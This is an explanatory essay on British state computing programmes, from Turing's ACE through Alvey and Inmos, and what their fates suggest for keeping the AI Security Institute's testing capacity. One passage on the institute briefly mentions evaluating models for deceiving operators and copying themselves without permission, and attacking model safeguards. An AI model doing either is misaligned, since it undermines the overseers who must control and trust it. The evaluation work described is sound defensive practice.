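# What failed British computing programmes teach about sustaining state AI safety capacity

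## Which British computing programmes are in question, and in what sense did they fail?

The British state has been building, buying and testing computers since the 1940s. Government scientists designed some of the earliest machines. Later governments backed a merger of the country's computer makers, owned a chip company, paid for a national research programme that included artificial intelligence (AI), and certified the security of commercial computer products. Few of these efforts kept the form their founders intended.

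Since 2023 the government has employed a team of specialists, now the AI Security Institute, to test the most advanced AI models. In July 2026 it abolished the department that housed the team. If there is a pattern to how British governments lose technical capacity, the institute may follow it, so it helps to know what happened to each earlier programme.

- 1945 to the 1950s: Alan Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government laboratory, and designed a computer there called the ACE. Turing left in 1948, two years before a cut-down version ran its first program. English Electric sold a commercial model from 1955.
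- 1964 to 1970: Harold Wilson's Labour government created the Ministry of Technology to modernise industry. In 1968 the ministry backed the merger that formed International Computers Limited (ICL), the largest British computer maker. Edward Heath's Conservative government abolished the ministry in 1970.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill published a review of AI research that put real benefits at least 25 years away. It "blighted" the field in Britain, in the view of Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*.
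- 1978 to 1989: The National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, founded the chipmaker Inmos. The government sold it to the electronics and music group Thorn EMI in 1984, and Thorn EMI sold it to the European firm SGS-Thomson in 1989, as The Independent reported.
- 1983 to 1990: The Alvey Programme paid companies and universities to do computing research together, in answer to a Japanese programme. Ministers backed a plan costing about £350 million over five years, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.
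- From 1991: The Communications-Electronics Security Group, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran a scheme with the trade department to certify the security of computer products. Licensed private laboratories did the testing. The National Cyber Security Centre absorbed the group in 2016.
- 2023 to the present: A Conservative government promised Edinburgh University an exascale supercomputer, one able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Its Labour successor shelved the £800 million plan in August 2024, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, and then funded a new national machine at Edinburgh in June 2025.

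### Five outcomes that "failure" lumps together

A government can cancel a programme before it meets its aims, or let it run its full term and then decline to fund another. It can sell what it owns. It can keep buying from one supplier until it can no longer judge, challenge or replace that supplier, which is known as procurement capture. It can also keep the organisation, its name and its building but lose the people who knew how to do the work.

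Each of these has a different remedy. Better pay can help a body keep its engineers, but a body whose minister wants to close it needs some other protection, such as a law securing its existence. The table lists each case under the outcome that fits it best, though several fit more than one.

| Case | Main outcome | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| NPL's early computers | Drained of skilled staff, in part | A commercial computer, and later research on networks |
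| Ministry of Technology | Cancelled early | ICL |
| ICL as supplier to government | Captured by a supplier | A large British computer maker, until Fujitsu bought control in 1990 |
| AI research after Lighthill | Cancelled early, in part | A small academic community |
| Inmos | Sold | Chip designers in Bristol |
| Alvey Programme | Completed, not renewed at the same scale | Trained researchers, and ties between firms and universities |
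| Computer security testers | None of the five, clearly | The function itself, in a new body |
| Exascale supercomputer | Cancelled early, then revived | A replacement project on the same university's site |

Even the word "cancelled" is contested. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated money to it, as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, relying on a promise from ministers that nobody had budgeted for. EPCC (2026), the newsletter of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, gives early 2027 as the expected date for choosing a supplier and early 2028 for the start of service, so the cancellation now looks more like a delay of some years.

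The Ministry of Technology is an awkward fit for a different reason. When Heath closed it after six years, he may have been finishing a process the ministry had already begun. The historian Tom Kelsey (2023) argues in *When Missions Fail* that the ministry was itself winding down the state's research establishment. By 1970 the Labour government had a plan to merge the state laboratories and run them largely on commercial lines.

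British AI research was funded through a flow of grants rather than a single programme, and this funding declined after the Lighthill report. Lighthill had divided AI into three parts and judged them separately. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review by a former trade department official, reports a consensus that this theoretical division had a greater effect once administrators acted on it, and that support for AI as a whole suffered as a result.

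Alvey ran its full term and had a much smaller successor. A trade minister told the Commons that the government launched an "information engineering advanced technology programme" in mid-1988, according to Hansard's *Alvey programme*. Ostler compares Alvey's £200 million of public money over five years with less than £60 million over three for the successor, a fall from about £40 million a year to under £20 million. The trade department then closed its advanced technology programmes in September 1993, according to Hansard (1994). So it is roughly right to say that Alvey was "not renewed" at the same scale, but funding did not stop when it ended.

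The government had put £65.9 million into Inmos by the end of 1983 and sold its shares at a profit of £29.6 million, according to official figures in Hansard (1992). Norman Tebbit, the minister who announced the sale, told the Commons that it vindicated the state's support (Hansard, 1984). MPs on both sides asked what would stop a later sale abroad, and Tebbit answered that the best security was the company's own success. Inmos was sold abroad five years later. It had been a good investment for the government, so it failed only if the aim was to keep a chipmaker in British hands.

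Capture is easily confused with buying British, but a captured buyer can no longer tell when a purchase is bad. ICL is a candidate for capture because government departments depended on it for so long, favouring it when they bought large computers for more than a decade after the 1968 merger. Alvey's managers also bought British, ordering a new and untried GEC computer in bulk for their researchers purely out of patriotism. But they could still recognise a bad purchase, and the programme's director, Brian Oakley, later called the decision "an expensive mistake", as Ostler recounts.

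The loss of skilled staff is the hardest outcome to put a date on, because no minister announces it. Kelsey reports that government departments employed about 18,000 scientific civil servants in the late 1960s and 7,300 in 1997. These figures cover all of science, of which computing was a small part. The fall also overstates the loss to the country, because the count drops whenever a laboratory leaves the civil service, even if its staff keep working there, as happened when a private contractor took over the management of NPL in 1995. It is still a fair indication that departments had far fewer scientists to tell ministers whether a technical claim was true.

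Most of what lasted from these programmes was people and know-how. Donald Davies worked on Turing's machine at NPL and in the 1960s devised packet switching there, the way the internet sends data in small blocks. David May, the architect of Inmos's best-known chip, said in The Register's *David May, parallel processing pioneer* (2011) that engineers at the old Inmos site in Bristol, which by then had another owner, were developing products with sales of more than a billion dollars a year. Oakley, in *Look Back in Alvey*, credits Alvey with a pool of highly skilled technologists and better collaboration between industry and universities, but concedes that few commercially successful products had followed. May and Oakley are judging their own work, but Oakley's concession makes the rest of his claim more believable, and Georghiou, who helped to evaluate Alvey from outside, also found that it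 had strengthened academic research.

These benefits mostly ended up outside the state, which is roughly what an industrial programme is meant to achieve. A chip designer who leaves Inmos for another firm in Bristol still benefits the British economy. But when a tester leaves a government testing body, the state loses judgement it needs for its own decisions.

### How the British state pays for technical work

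Most public money for technical work starts with the Treasury, the finance ministry. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years ahead, usually with separate limits for day-to-day costs and for capital such as buildings and machines. Parliament then approves the money each year. Ministers can announce a project between reviews, but announcing it does not reserve any money.

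The exascale computer fell into that gap. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) shelved it, officials said the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that the department had been on course to underspend that year. Both claims can be true, because spare cash in one year is not a commitment to pay for a machine over many years. Firm funding came only with the next spending review, when the Chancellor confirmed up to £750 million (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). Well before then, Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, had asked for a long-term plan that could outlast "political whim".

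One way a department can spend its budget is to employ scientists directly, and the post-war state did a great deal of this. According to figures Kelsey reproduces, the government spent £151.6 million on civil research and development in 1962. The Atomic Energy Authority, which Kelsey places between a nationalised industry and a state laboratory, received £50 million of it. The Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, then NPL's parent, had £21.4 million, and universities and learned societies together had £24 million.

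A department can also pass money to research councils, which choose among researchers' proposals, largely on the advice of other scientists. The councils now sit inside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), an arm's-length body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Government money for the new Edinburgh machine goes through UKRI, as EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) explains. Distance from ministers does not guarantee continuity. UKRI decided to close the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than 12 months before the replacement arrives, which EPCC's director called inexplicable.

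The trade department, the Ministry of Defence and the Science and Engineering Research Council jointly funded and managed Alvey, according to Hansard (1988). Companies also paid part of the cost. Of the £350 million total, universities were to carry out £50 million of research and industry £300 million, with the government paying around £200 million. That would be consistent with the state paying for all of the university research and half of the industrial research. Ministers made the government's share depend on industry producing its own, so a company that lost interest could also shrink the public programme.

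Inmos differed from the other programmes because the National Enterprise Board bought shares in it, which the state could then sell. Research grants and teams of testers have no resale value, so a sale, one of the five outcomes, is unlikely for the AI Security Institute, at least in the form it took with Inmos.

### The AI Security Institute and what an evaluation involves

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside central government that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Some developers grant it pre-deployment access, which lets its staff test a model before public release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it can fail. Testers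 might measure how much of a cyber attack a model can carry out, or attack its safeguards, by hand or with automated tools, to see whether it will then help with something it should refuse. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early evaluations: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. Under the paper's terms, the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and has no responsibility for release decisions. It may also miss things, because evaluators can underestimate what a model is able to do. AISI belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* split that department's functions among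 other ministries and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

### An official reading of the history

Shortly before DSIT disappeared, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote *24 Months*, an essay that draws "three hard lessons" for Britain from earlier waves of technology. Kendall argues first that Britain had the scientists and the early companies in the internet and mobile booms, but the companies sold out early, moved abroad or lost to rivals with stronger backing at home. The second lesson, from social media, is that a government has little influence over firms whose headquarters and lawmakers are overseas. On national security, Kendall argues that a country that cannot run, evaluate and secure advanced AI for itself has outsourced part of its defence.

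Of the programmes in the timeline, Kendall discusses only Inmos, and only as a success. Kendall calls the Callaghan government's backing of the company a "brave procurement decision" that started a chip industry in Bristol and Wales, and says Britain should have made fifty more like it. But the state bought shares in Inmos rather than its products, and a government that wants to copy the decision needs to know the difference. Kendall omits the 1984 sale, although the essay's opening lesson is a warning about companies being sold early and later owned abroad. Kendall also credits Inmos alumni with helping to build Arm, the chip designer. Perhaps some did, but the first Arm processor came from Acorn Computers in Cambridge, so the link between the public investment in Inmos and Britain's most valuable technology company is less direct than Kendall suggests.

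Kelsey draws almost the opposite lesson from the post-war record, that the great error was to keep projects going. British governments spent decades on the supersonic airliner Concorde and a home-grown type of nuclear reactor, and lost around £33 billion on the two in 2023 prices, according to an estimate Kelsey takes from the economist David Henderson. One reason was that engineers inside the state who favoured the projects dominated the advice reaching ministers. Kelsey thinks the government was right to cut back in the 1970s, and advises a medium-sized country to work with allies and international companies and to be selective about what it keeps at home. This account makes it harder to treat every cancellation as a mistake, but it does not refute Kendall, because aircraft and reactors are very different from software and Kelsey says little about computers.

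Kendall's remedies are mostly industrial: more computing power, a trillion-pound British company, government contracts for British firms, AI in every department, and stronger national control of the technology. Kendall praises AISI as an institute "that the world relies on", but none of the proposals deals with how to keep it staffed, funded or independent. The essay also doesn't mention Alvey, the largest of the earlier programmes to include AI and the one that had its own team of evaluators.

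## What did the Alvey Programme achieve, and why was it not renewed?

In 1981 Japanese officials and researchers presented their Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo. They planned computers that would work on many parts of a problem at once and reason by formal logic. A team from Britain's Department of Industry attended and reported that Japan was about to take the lead in computing. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 61 interviews, treats the Tokyo visit as one of several causes of the Alvey Programme. The computer maker ICL had nearly collapsed, and the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), which funded university research, was proposing to cut its support for computing by a quarter. Officials at the council also had their own reasons for wanting a new programme.

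In 1982 ministers asked John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, to chair a committee of inquiry. Most of its twelve members came from electronics companies and government. It had no academics at first and never had a member representing computer users. Alvey tried to start with the market because he thought the plan would need something like a business case. "I flogged that for about an hour", he recalled in a later memoir by Brian Oakley and the journalist Kenneth Owen (reviewed by Ostler). He then gave up, and the committee organised its plan around technologies instead.

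The committee wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost. Ministers negotiated a smaller share, and in April 1983 they announced £110 million from the industry department, £50 million from SERC and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence, leaving companies to contribute £150 million. In the Lords, the government justified the programme by calling the task "beyond the resources of any single enterprise", according to Hansard.

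Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to the programme, which is a little surprising given how much it disliked industrial subsidy. Georghiou repeats an allegation that Arnold Weinstock, chief executive of the electronics company GEC, persuaded Thatcher. Keliher also found that the two had spoken, but thinks the conversation served more to reassure than to decide the matter.

### How the Directorate worked

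Oakley, who had previously run the science research council, became director of the new Alvey Directorate. It formally belonged to the trade department but had its own premises in Millbank Tower and a good deal of freedom. Officials from the three funding bodies worked there alongside staff on loan from industry. GEC supplied the deputy director, Laurence Clarke, and Plessey, another electronics company, supplied one of the technical directors. Thatcher had wanted a small staff and steering committee, but Keliher reports that people in the programme deliberately got round both limits.

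The Directorate divided the research into four main areas:

- Very large scale integration: putting far more components on a chip, and writing the software to design such chips.
- Software engineering: methods for building large programs that work reliably.
- Intelligent knowledge-based systems: AI under another name. Georghiou explains that academics chose the label to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review.
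- Man-machine interface: speech and image processing, displays, and the study of how people use computers.

One gap in the division was computer architecture, which was at the centre of the Japanese project but had no element of its own until 1986. Oakley called this "a mistake" in an interview for *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a thesis about how British officials handled Alvey and its European counterpart.

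All of this was supposed to be pre-competitive research, meaning work that rival firms can share because it comes before the products they would sell against each other. Keliher imagines scientists from GEC, STC and Racal developing a process together, which the companies then use separately in a radar, a weapons guidance system and a field telephone. To get funding, firms and universities formed a consortium and applied to the Directorate, which judged the technical merits. The state paid its share of the costs only after the partners had also signed a collaboration agreement with one another.

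These steps took a long time. By July 1985, the Directorate had approved 192 projects and the government had allocated £133 million to them, but it had spent only £10 million by the end of June, according to Hansard (1985). Some gap is normal because grants pay for work over several years, but this was less than a tenth of the allocation, two years into the programme's notional five-year life. Seventeen projects had waited more than three months after approval for a full offer of money, and three had waited more than a year. The minister, Geoffrey Pattie, blamed SERC's difficulty in paying for the academic share of some projects, and said others were still waiting for the partners to sign their agreements.

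Skilled people were scarce too. One industrialist, speaking to Keliher, estimated that Britain had only 700 or 800 specialists able to do the work when Alvey began, and 2,000 or more a few years later. A member of the Directorate thought it could perhaps have used 50% more money, but not three or four times as much, because "we just didn't have the people".

A few large firms did much of the industrial research. According to figures that Ringrose reproduces, ICL and its parent STC held 68 contracts between them, GEC 66, Plessey 39 and British Telecom 31. Keliher argues that the government negotiated from a weak position because industry had the technical expertise and a dominant role inside the Directorate, and that the research leaned towards defence and telecommunications as a result. I think the concentration was partly due to Britain having few firms able to make advanced chips. Bill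 Fawcett, who directed the chip programme, made that point in the Oakley and Owen memoir, but also questioned paying GEC and Plessey for things "they would not do anyway". The subsidy was wasted if the firms would have done the research without it, and it steered them badly if they had good reason not to do the research. Officials who relied on those same firms for advice were badly placed to tell which was true.

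### What the evaluators found

The trade department and the research council commissioned researchers at the Universities of Manchester and Sussex to evaluate the programme while it was running. The researchers worked from 1983 to 1990, so they could follow projects as they progressed and raise problems early. Their final report was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991).

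Georghiou, one of the evaluators, summarises the results as mixed. The programme largely met its technical objectives, built a large community of researchers and gave British industry a new competence. But the academics were especially critical of their industrial partners, and few firms were willing or able to turn the results into products. Projects also had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. One was delayed because it had to use British hardware, which the evaluators were told was like driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari. The overall verdict was downbeat, largely because GEC, Plessey and other leading participants were losing ground in the market.

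Ostler is harsher. By 1990 Britain had less of an advanced chip industry than when Alvey began, and Ostler saw no evidence that collaboration had made companies adopt new technology any faster. These points describe the industry fairly but are weaker as a judgement on the programme, because nobody knows how the same companies would have done without it, and a single research programme was never likely to determine GEC's fate.

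Claims of later success need the same care. Georghiou describes a Racal project on mobile information systems as an important step towards the Vodafone network. But Alvey announced its first major collaborative project in April 1984 and Vodafone launched in 1985, so the research had very little time to contribute. The evidence that the AI work succeeded is stronger. The Directorate gave it more money than originally planned, and Ringrose counts it among the programme's most successful parts. But Georghiou thinks the lack of commercial follow-up contributed to a second "winter" for the field.

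### The IT86 proposal

In February 1986, with most of the money committed, the Directorate set up a committee to plan what should come next. Austin Bide of the drug company Glaxo chaired it, and people called it the Bide committee or IT86. Well over a hundred people served on it and its working parties, including people from companies that used computers, such as Barclays and Sainsbury's, a group the Alvey committee had left out.

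Accounts differ on who was behind the committee. A senior civil servant insisted to Keliher that industry had set it up, but also said that everyone expected an industrial proposal to carry more weight than one from officials. Ringrose calls it clearly a trade department effort, and Bide's own recollection supports this: "they had already decided what they were going to do". Staff of the Directorate sat on the committee as "ex-officio" members, and department officials helped to draft the report. So people who stood to run the next programme had helped to write the case for it, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

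The committee reported in November 1986 and asked for a five-year programme worth more than £1 billion, with £425 million from the state. About half would pay for Alvey-style research. The rest would go to "applications", in which suppliers and users would build working systems together, such as safe software for railway signals or electronic payment in shops. A body very like the Alvey Directorate would run the programme. The report contained no detailed costing and, as Keliher points out, no attempt to quantify the benefits.

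Pattie called the report "impressive and constructive" and shelved it until European research negotiations were over. By April 1987 he had agreed to fund the applications in full and the research at a reduced level, according to the two officials who drafted the reply, but decided to wait until after the June election to approach Thatcher. Thatcher won the election and sacked Pattie. The new trade secretary, David Young, and his deputy, Kenneth Clarke, gave no answer for months. In November 1987 the government was "still considering" the recommendations, according to Hansard (1987).

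The delay itself did damage. In August 1987 GEC abandoned several of its Alvey chip projects, including one worth £8.6 million, and blamed uncertainty about what would follow the programme. That autumn, the evaluators warned that research teams were already breaking up.

Young finally turned the proposal down in a White Paper in January 1988. The trade department would put £29 million over three years into a small national programme, and SERC would add £55 million. Young was also committing about £200 million to the second phase of ESPRIT, the European Community's programme of shared computing research, which brought the total to roughly £284 million. Bide's committee had wanted £425 million, including £135 million for Britain's contribution to ESPRIT, though the two totals cover slightly different periods. Young was offering less money, but the larger change was that most of it would go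 through Brussels.

Kenneth Warren, the Conservative chairman of the Commons trade and industry committee, complained the next year that the Bide report had "received no response" (Hansard, 1989). Ministers regarded the White Paper as their response. It settled the question of money, but Bide's committee had spent most of a year on the subject and might reasonably have expected a reply to its arguments.

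### Why ministers turned it down

Weak commercial results are unlikely to explain why Alvey was not renewed, because ministers could not yet have known how the research would turn out. The National Audit Office's value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), came out in March 1988, two months after the White Paper. The final evaluation was three years away, and some Alvey projects were due to run until 1991–92, according to Hansard (1988). Ministers could see, however, that the companies were struggling. Alastair Macdonald, the senior trade department official for computing, told Ringrose that several of the firms were "not half as strong" as they had been in 1981 and 1982. The state of the industry probably made ministers less keen on renewal.

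John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser and a former IBM executive, objected instead to the design. He supported the computer industry but believed that pre-competitive research added no value to the economy and that the money went to companies already used to the state paying for most of their research. Bide's committee had partly met this criticism by proposing applications closer to the market, but Kenneth Clarke held that the closer research came to the market, the more industry should pay for it. Together, the two objections left very little that the state could fund.

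The government's official economic philosophy was much the same in 1983 as in 1988, but the ministers in charge of the trade department had changed. Kenneth Baker, who had championed Alvey, believed in supporting industry, while Young had come to office wanting the state to do less of it. Since Pattie had been ready to approve a reduced version only months earlier, I think the change of ministers was probably the deciding factor in Alvey not being renewed, though it is less clear that Pattie could have won Thatcher's agreement.

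Young also had a practical reason to refuse. Under a Treasury rule, Britain's share of any growth in European computing research since 1984 came out of the trade department's budget. Every extra pound for ESPRIT therefore left a pound less for research at home, unless the department could win it back in the annual budget negotiations. Thatcher had resisted the European research budget for months, but the government gave way in July 1987, which made a national programme harder to afford. Britain was still getting back about £1.25 in research spending for every £1 it put into the European budget. A general shortage of money before July 1987 is a less convincing explanation. Ringrose points to a fall in the department's spending on information technology research, from £35.7 million in 1984–85 to a planned £14.9 million two years later, but over the same period its spending on Alvey rose from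 £5.5 million to £28.5 million, so the total went up slightly.

The remaining explanation is that Alvey was always meant to end. Everyone described it as a five-year programme, and from the start the Treasury had wanted to know when the demands for money would stop. But no law set a closing date, and officials had drawn up no plan for winding it down. One senior official told Keliher that the five years were "purely notional". Timothy Walker, the civil servant who took over the Directorate in November 1987, later gave the best argument for stopping, which was that if Alvey had reduced the barriers to collaboration, the job was done, and if it hadn't, there was no point in trying again. This assumes that the barriers stay down after the funding ends, and the break-up of teams in 1987 gives some reason to doubt that. Ostler adds that researchers plan their careers around funding, so a government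 that builds up a field for five years and then withdraws makes it harder for them to commit to the next one.

Alvey's fixed term mattered mostly because it made it easy for ministers to refuse to renew the programme. They could leave the Bide report unanswered until the money ran out, without ever having to close Alvey, and few people outside the industry would notice.

### What lasted and what was lost

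The ties between firms and universities, both in Britain and in Europe, lasted after the funding ended. Ostler calls this the "dinner party effect" and considers it a real benefit, though not the one the government had advertised. Georghiou reports that later British and European programmes copied Alvey's way of organising projects. The journalist John Stansell reported in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that Alvey was also praised for attracting leading scientists back to Britain.

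The Directorate survived for a few months, but only in name. Other parts of Whitehall had resented an office that spent three departments' money and made its own decisions, and even officials who wanted a successor concluded that it could not be as independent. In November 1987 the trade department replaced Laurence Clarke, who had been acting director since Oakley's retirement, with Walker, who had been Young's private secretary. SERC, which was still paying for the university research, learned of the change five days before it happened. The office moved into the trade department's buildings and became the Information Engineering Directorate.

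Industrial specialists still worked there, but on two-year loans, in less senior grades and without the power to commit money. Kenneth Clarke insisted on personally approving any project that needed £50,000 or more of public support, and officials told Ringrose that this created an enormous backlog. The Ministry of Defence had already decided to keep its money for defence research. The Labour MP Jeremy Bray told the Commons that relying on ESPRIT left "a void" in support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988).

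It is hard to say how much technical judgement the state lost, because much of it came from people who were only on loan. Oakley went to the software company Logica, and David Thomas, who had run the AI programme, went to Imperial College. The government clearly lost an office where people who understood the technology could decide what to fund, and it would have to recruit from scratch when it wanted one again.

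## Who stopped the other programmes, and on what grounds?

The Conservatives both started Alvey and declined to renew it, so a computing programme can end without a change of government. Elections may explain why some other programmes stopped. Heath closed the Ministry of Technology four months after winning power, and Labour shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer within a month of taking office. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a new government may be finishing what the old one began, or admitting that the money was never there. A better test is whether the programme would probably have continued if the old government had won.

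| Case | Last change of governing party | The stop | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Technology | June 1970 | October 1970 | Edward Heath, Prime Minister |
| AI research after Lighthill | June 1970 | February 1973, for the main robot project | Science Research Council |
| Inmos | May 1979 | July 1984 | Norman Tebbit, trade secretary |
| Exascale supercomputer | July 2024 | August 2024 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary |

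### The Ministry of Technology

Wilson's government created the ministry in 1964 partly because it believed Britain spent too little on research and development. According to Kelsey, the ministry's officials later worked out that this was false. By then the ministry had grown into something like the old Ministry of Supply, which had run much of the arms and aircraft industries. Labour wanted to use it to move state research away from defence, aviation and nuclear power and towards smaller projects that were more likely to make money.

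Heath was a well-known critic of governments that tried to pick winning companies. He broke up the ministry and put most of its civil work into a new Department of Trade and Industry. He also separated military from civil research, and shifted influence from the laboratory that supplied research to the "customer", the department that wanted it.

The amount of money at stake is hard to estimate because Heath mostly moved functions between departments. The ministry's largest commitments continued after it closed. Concorde still employed more than 24,000 people in Britain in the early 1970s, and ICL remained a favoured supplier of computers to government.

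If Labour had won in 1970, the ministry would probably have survived. The state laboratories might not have benefited much, because Labour itself planned to commercialise them. That plan never took effect, so nobody knows how much of it the laboratories could have resisted. The election decided what happened to the ministry, but both parties had already stopped trusting state scientists to direct industrial research.

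### The Lighthill report

British AI research lost much of its support while Heath's government was still in office, but the Science Research Council (SRC) made the decision, not ministers. The SRC was the forerunner of the SERC, which later helped to pay for Alvey. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted it to buy an American DEC-10, the computer that most US researchers used. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council seems to have been worried about costs.

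In September 1971 its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluids. Lighthill had no background in AI and spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar reports finding expenses in Lighthill's papers for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

Lighthill finished in July 1972, and the council later published the report along with several replies as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose:

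- Category A, advanced automation: machines that take over a particular job, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or proving theorems.
- Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system: models of how brains work, which researchers can compare with experiments on people and animals.
- Category B, the "bridge", or building robots: machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, which researchers justified by what they might contribute to the other two categories.

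Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had each made some respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Someone automating a factory has more in common with other engineers than with someone modelling the brain, so a funder could treat the two as separate subjects. AI was a single field only if the bridge research connected them. Lighthill found the results of that research even more disappointing, and the reasons for doing it unconvincing.

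One problem Lighthill identified was the "combinatorial explosion", which he thought had held back theorem proving in particular. A program that has ten options at each step and must look ten steps ahead has ten billion sequences to check. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further. Lighthill praised one program from the bridge category, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which could discuss and rearrange toy blocks in a simulated world, but he cautioned against generalising from one success.

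The published replies were more mixed than the report's later reputation suggests. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who studied the mind at Edinburgh, also thought AI's main value was in explaining human thought, but complained that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland thought the B in Lighthill's classification should stand for "basic" research, which he wanted the council to nurture.

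Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh robot project, had the most to lose. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), he argued that the supposed bridge was AI itself, the area where the study of computing meets the study of thinking. Psychologists had been central to the design of his robot, FREDDY, which could assemble simple toys from a pile of parts. If Michie was right, Lighthill had recommended keeping the neighbouring subjects and removing the one the council had asked about. John McCarthy, a leading American AI researcher, pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill listed the researchers he had consulted but no specific papers. McCarthy also thought that the three categories, if taken seriously, would exclude most of the field.

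Michie also objected to the council's procedure. In June 1972 its own computing committee had published a review that picked out machine intelligence for more support. Flowers had commissioned Lighthill's report separately and, according to Michie, never put it to the full council. Michie's claim may be too strong, because Agar mentions a submission Flowers made to the SRC, part of which reached Michie through a contact. Either way, the council in practice followed an outsider's unfavourable advice over favourable advice from specialists.

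FREDDY lost its funding in February 1973, about two months before the report came out. In May and June, American researchers wrote to Flowers to protest, and in June the BBC staged a debate, but these came too late to save the project. Michie writes that most of the trained researchers who lost their posts found new ones abroad. The next serious attempt to build up the field was the AI part of Alvey.

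Michie and Lighthill disagreed for years about whether this had done any harm. In 1982 Lighthill told the chairman of the council's successor that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill may have been partly right. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that the group's publicity and light teaching duties had made it unpopular with other departments, so some of the damage may have come from a local quarrel. But both men were defending their own record. Needham's view is better evidence because he had sided with Lighthill in the original exchange, yet in 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Either the council had cut too far in 1973 or the field had improved a good deal since.

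Agar argues that Lighthill's own views and a steer from the council helped shape the report, which is usually treated as an independent verdict on AI's broken promises. Throughout his career, Lighthill had believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, and the bridge research had no obvious user. The council gave him a preliminary steer even though it presented the inquiry as independent.

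This makes the report weaker evidence about the state of AI, since a funder worried about costs can choose an adviser who is likely to agree. It doesn't show that Lighthill was wrong, or that he would have concluded otherwise without the steer. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the council in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge. And Michie's department had helped launch a company to sell its programming software. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew this, because by Lighthill's own standard it should have counted in the department's favour.

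### Inmos

Inmos began with Richard Petritz, an American who wanted to found a chip company and recruit the British computer designer Iann Barron. Barron did not want to leave Britain. He recalls in *Inmos and the Transputer* that Petritz said part of the company could be in Britain if Barron could raise money there. Barron was already a consultant to the National Enterprise Board, which founded Inmos with the two men in 1978.

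The Conservatives took office in 1979 and sold Inmos five years later. The company opened a £30 million factory in Newport, south Wales, in 1982 (Grace's Guide, *Inmos*). The local Conservative MP later said people had known since 1980 that ministers would sell Inmos if it became profitable. Inmos lost £13.8 million in 1983 (Hansard, 1984) but began to make money in the last quarter of that year.

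The government then had several ways to withdraw. Private investors offered to put £30 million into new shares, but ministers delayed the plan because the company's prospects had improved, according to a written answer in Hansard (1984). They also considered selling shares in the United States, and the American telephone company AT&T made an offer. In July 1984 Tebbit accepted £95 million from Thorn EMI for the state's 76% stake, which valued the whole company at £125 million.

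Peter Shore, Labour's trade spokesman, accused Tebbit of selling Inmos for ideological reasons just as profits were growing, and of giving in to the Treasury. The Liberal MP Paddy Ashdown mentioned an American valuation of £200 million. Tebbit replied that his critics were comparing a real offer with speculative future values, and that he had put the company's industrial prospects ahead of the price. According to Hansard, he also reminded MPs of the Enterprise Board's other investments. The Board had lost £75 million on the toolmaker Alfred Herbert and £31 million on Nexos, more in total than Thorn EMI was paying for Inmos.

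Barron had expected the state to leave Inmos that year but told The Chip Letter's *Inmos and the Transputer* that the sale itself was "totally unexpected". He remembered a profit of about £15 million for 1984. Tech Monitor reported that under Thorn EMI, Inmos lost £17 million in one year and £10 million in the next. Together, those losses nearly equal the profit the government had made on its shares. The sale was well timed for taxpayers, although a recession in the chip industry was partly to blame for the losses and a better owner might have handled it differently.

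The company's most important product was the transputer, a chip with its own processor, memory and communication links. Engineers could wire many together to work on one problem at once. Shore called it "probably of world-shaking importance". According to Tech Monitor, Thorn EMI was already looking for a way out when buyers in Britain, the United States and Japan were starting to take the chip seriously. The transputer never displaced conventional processors.

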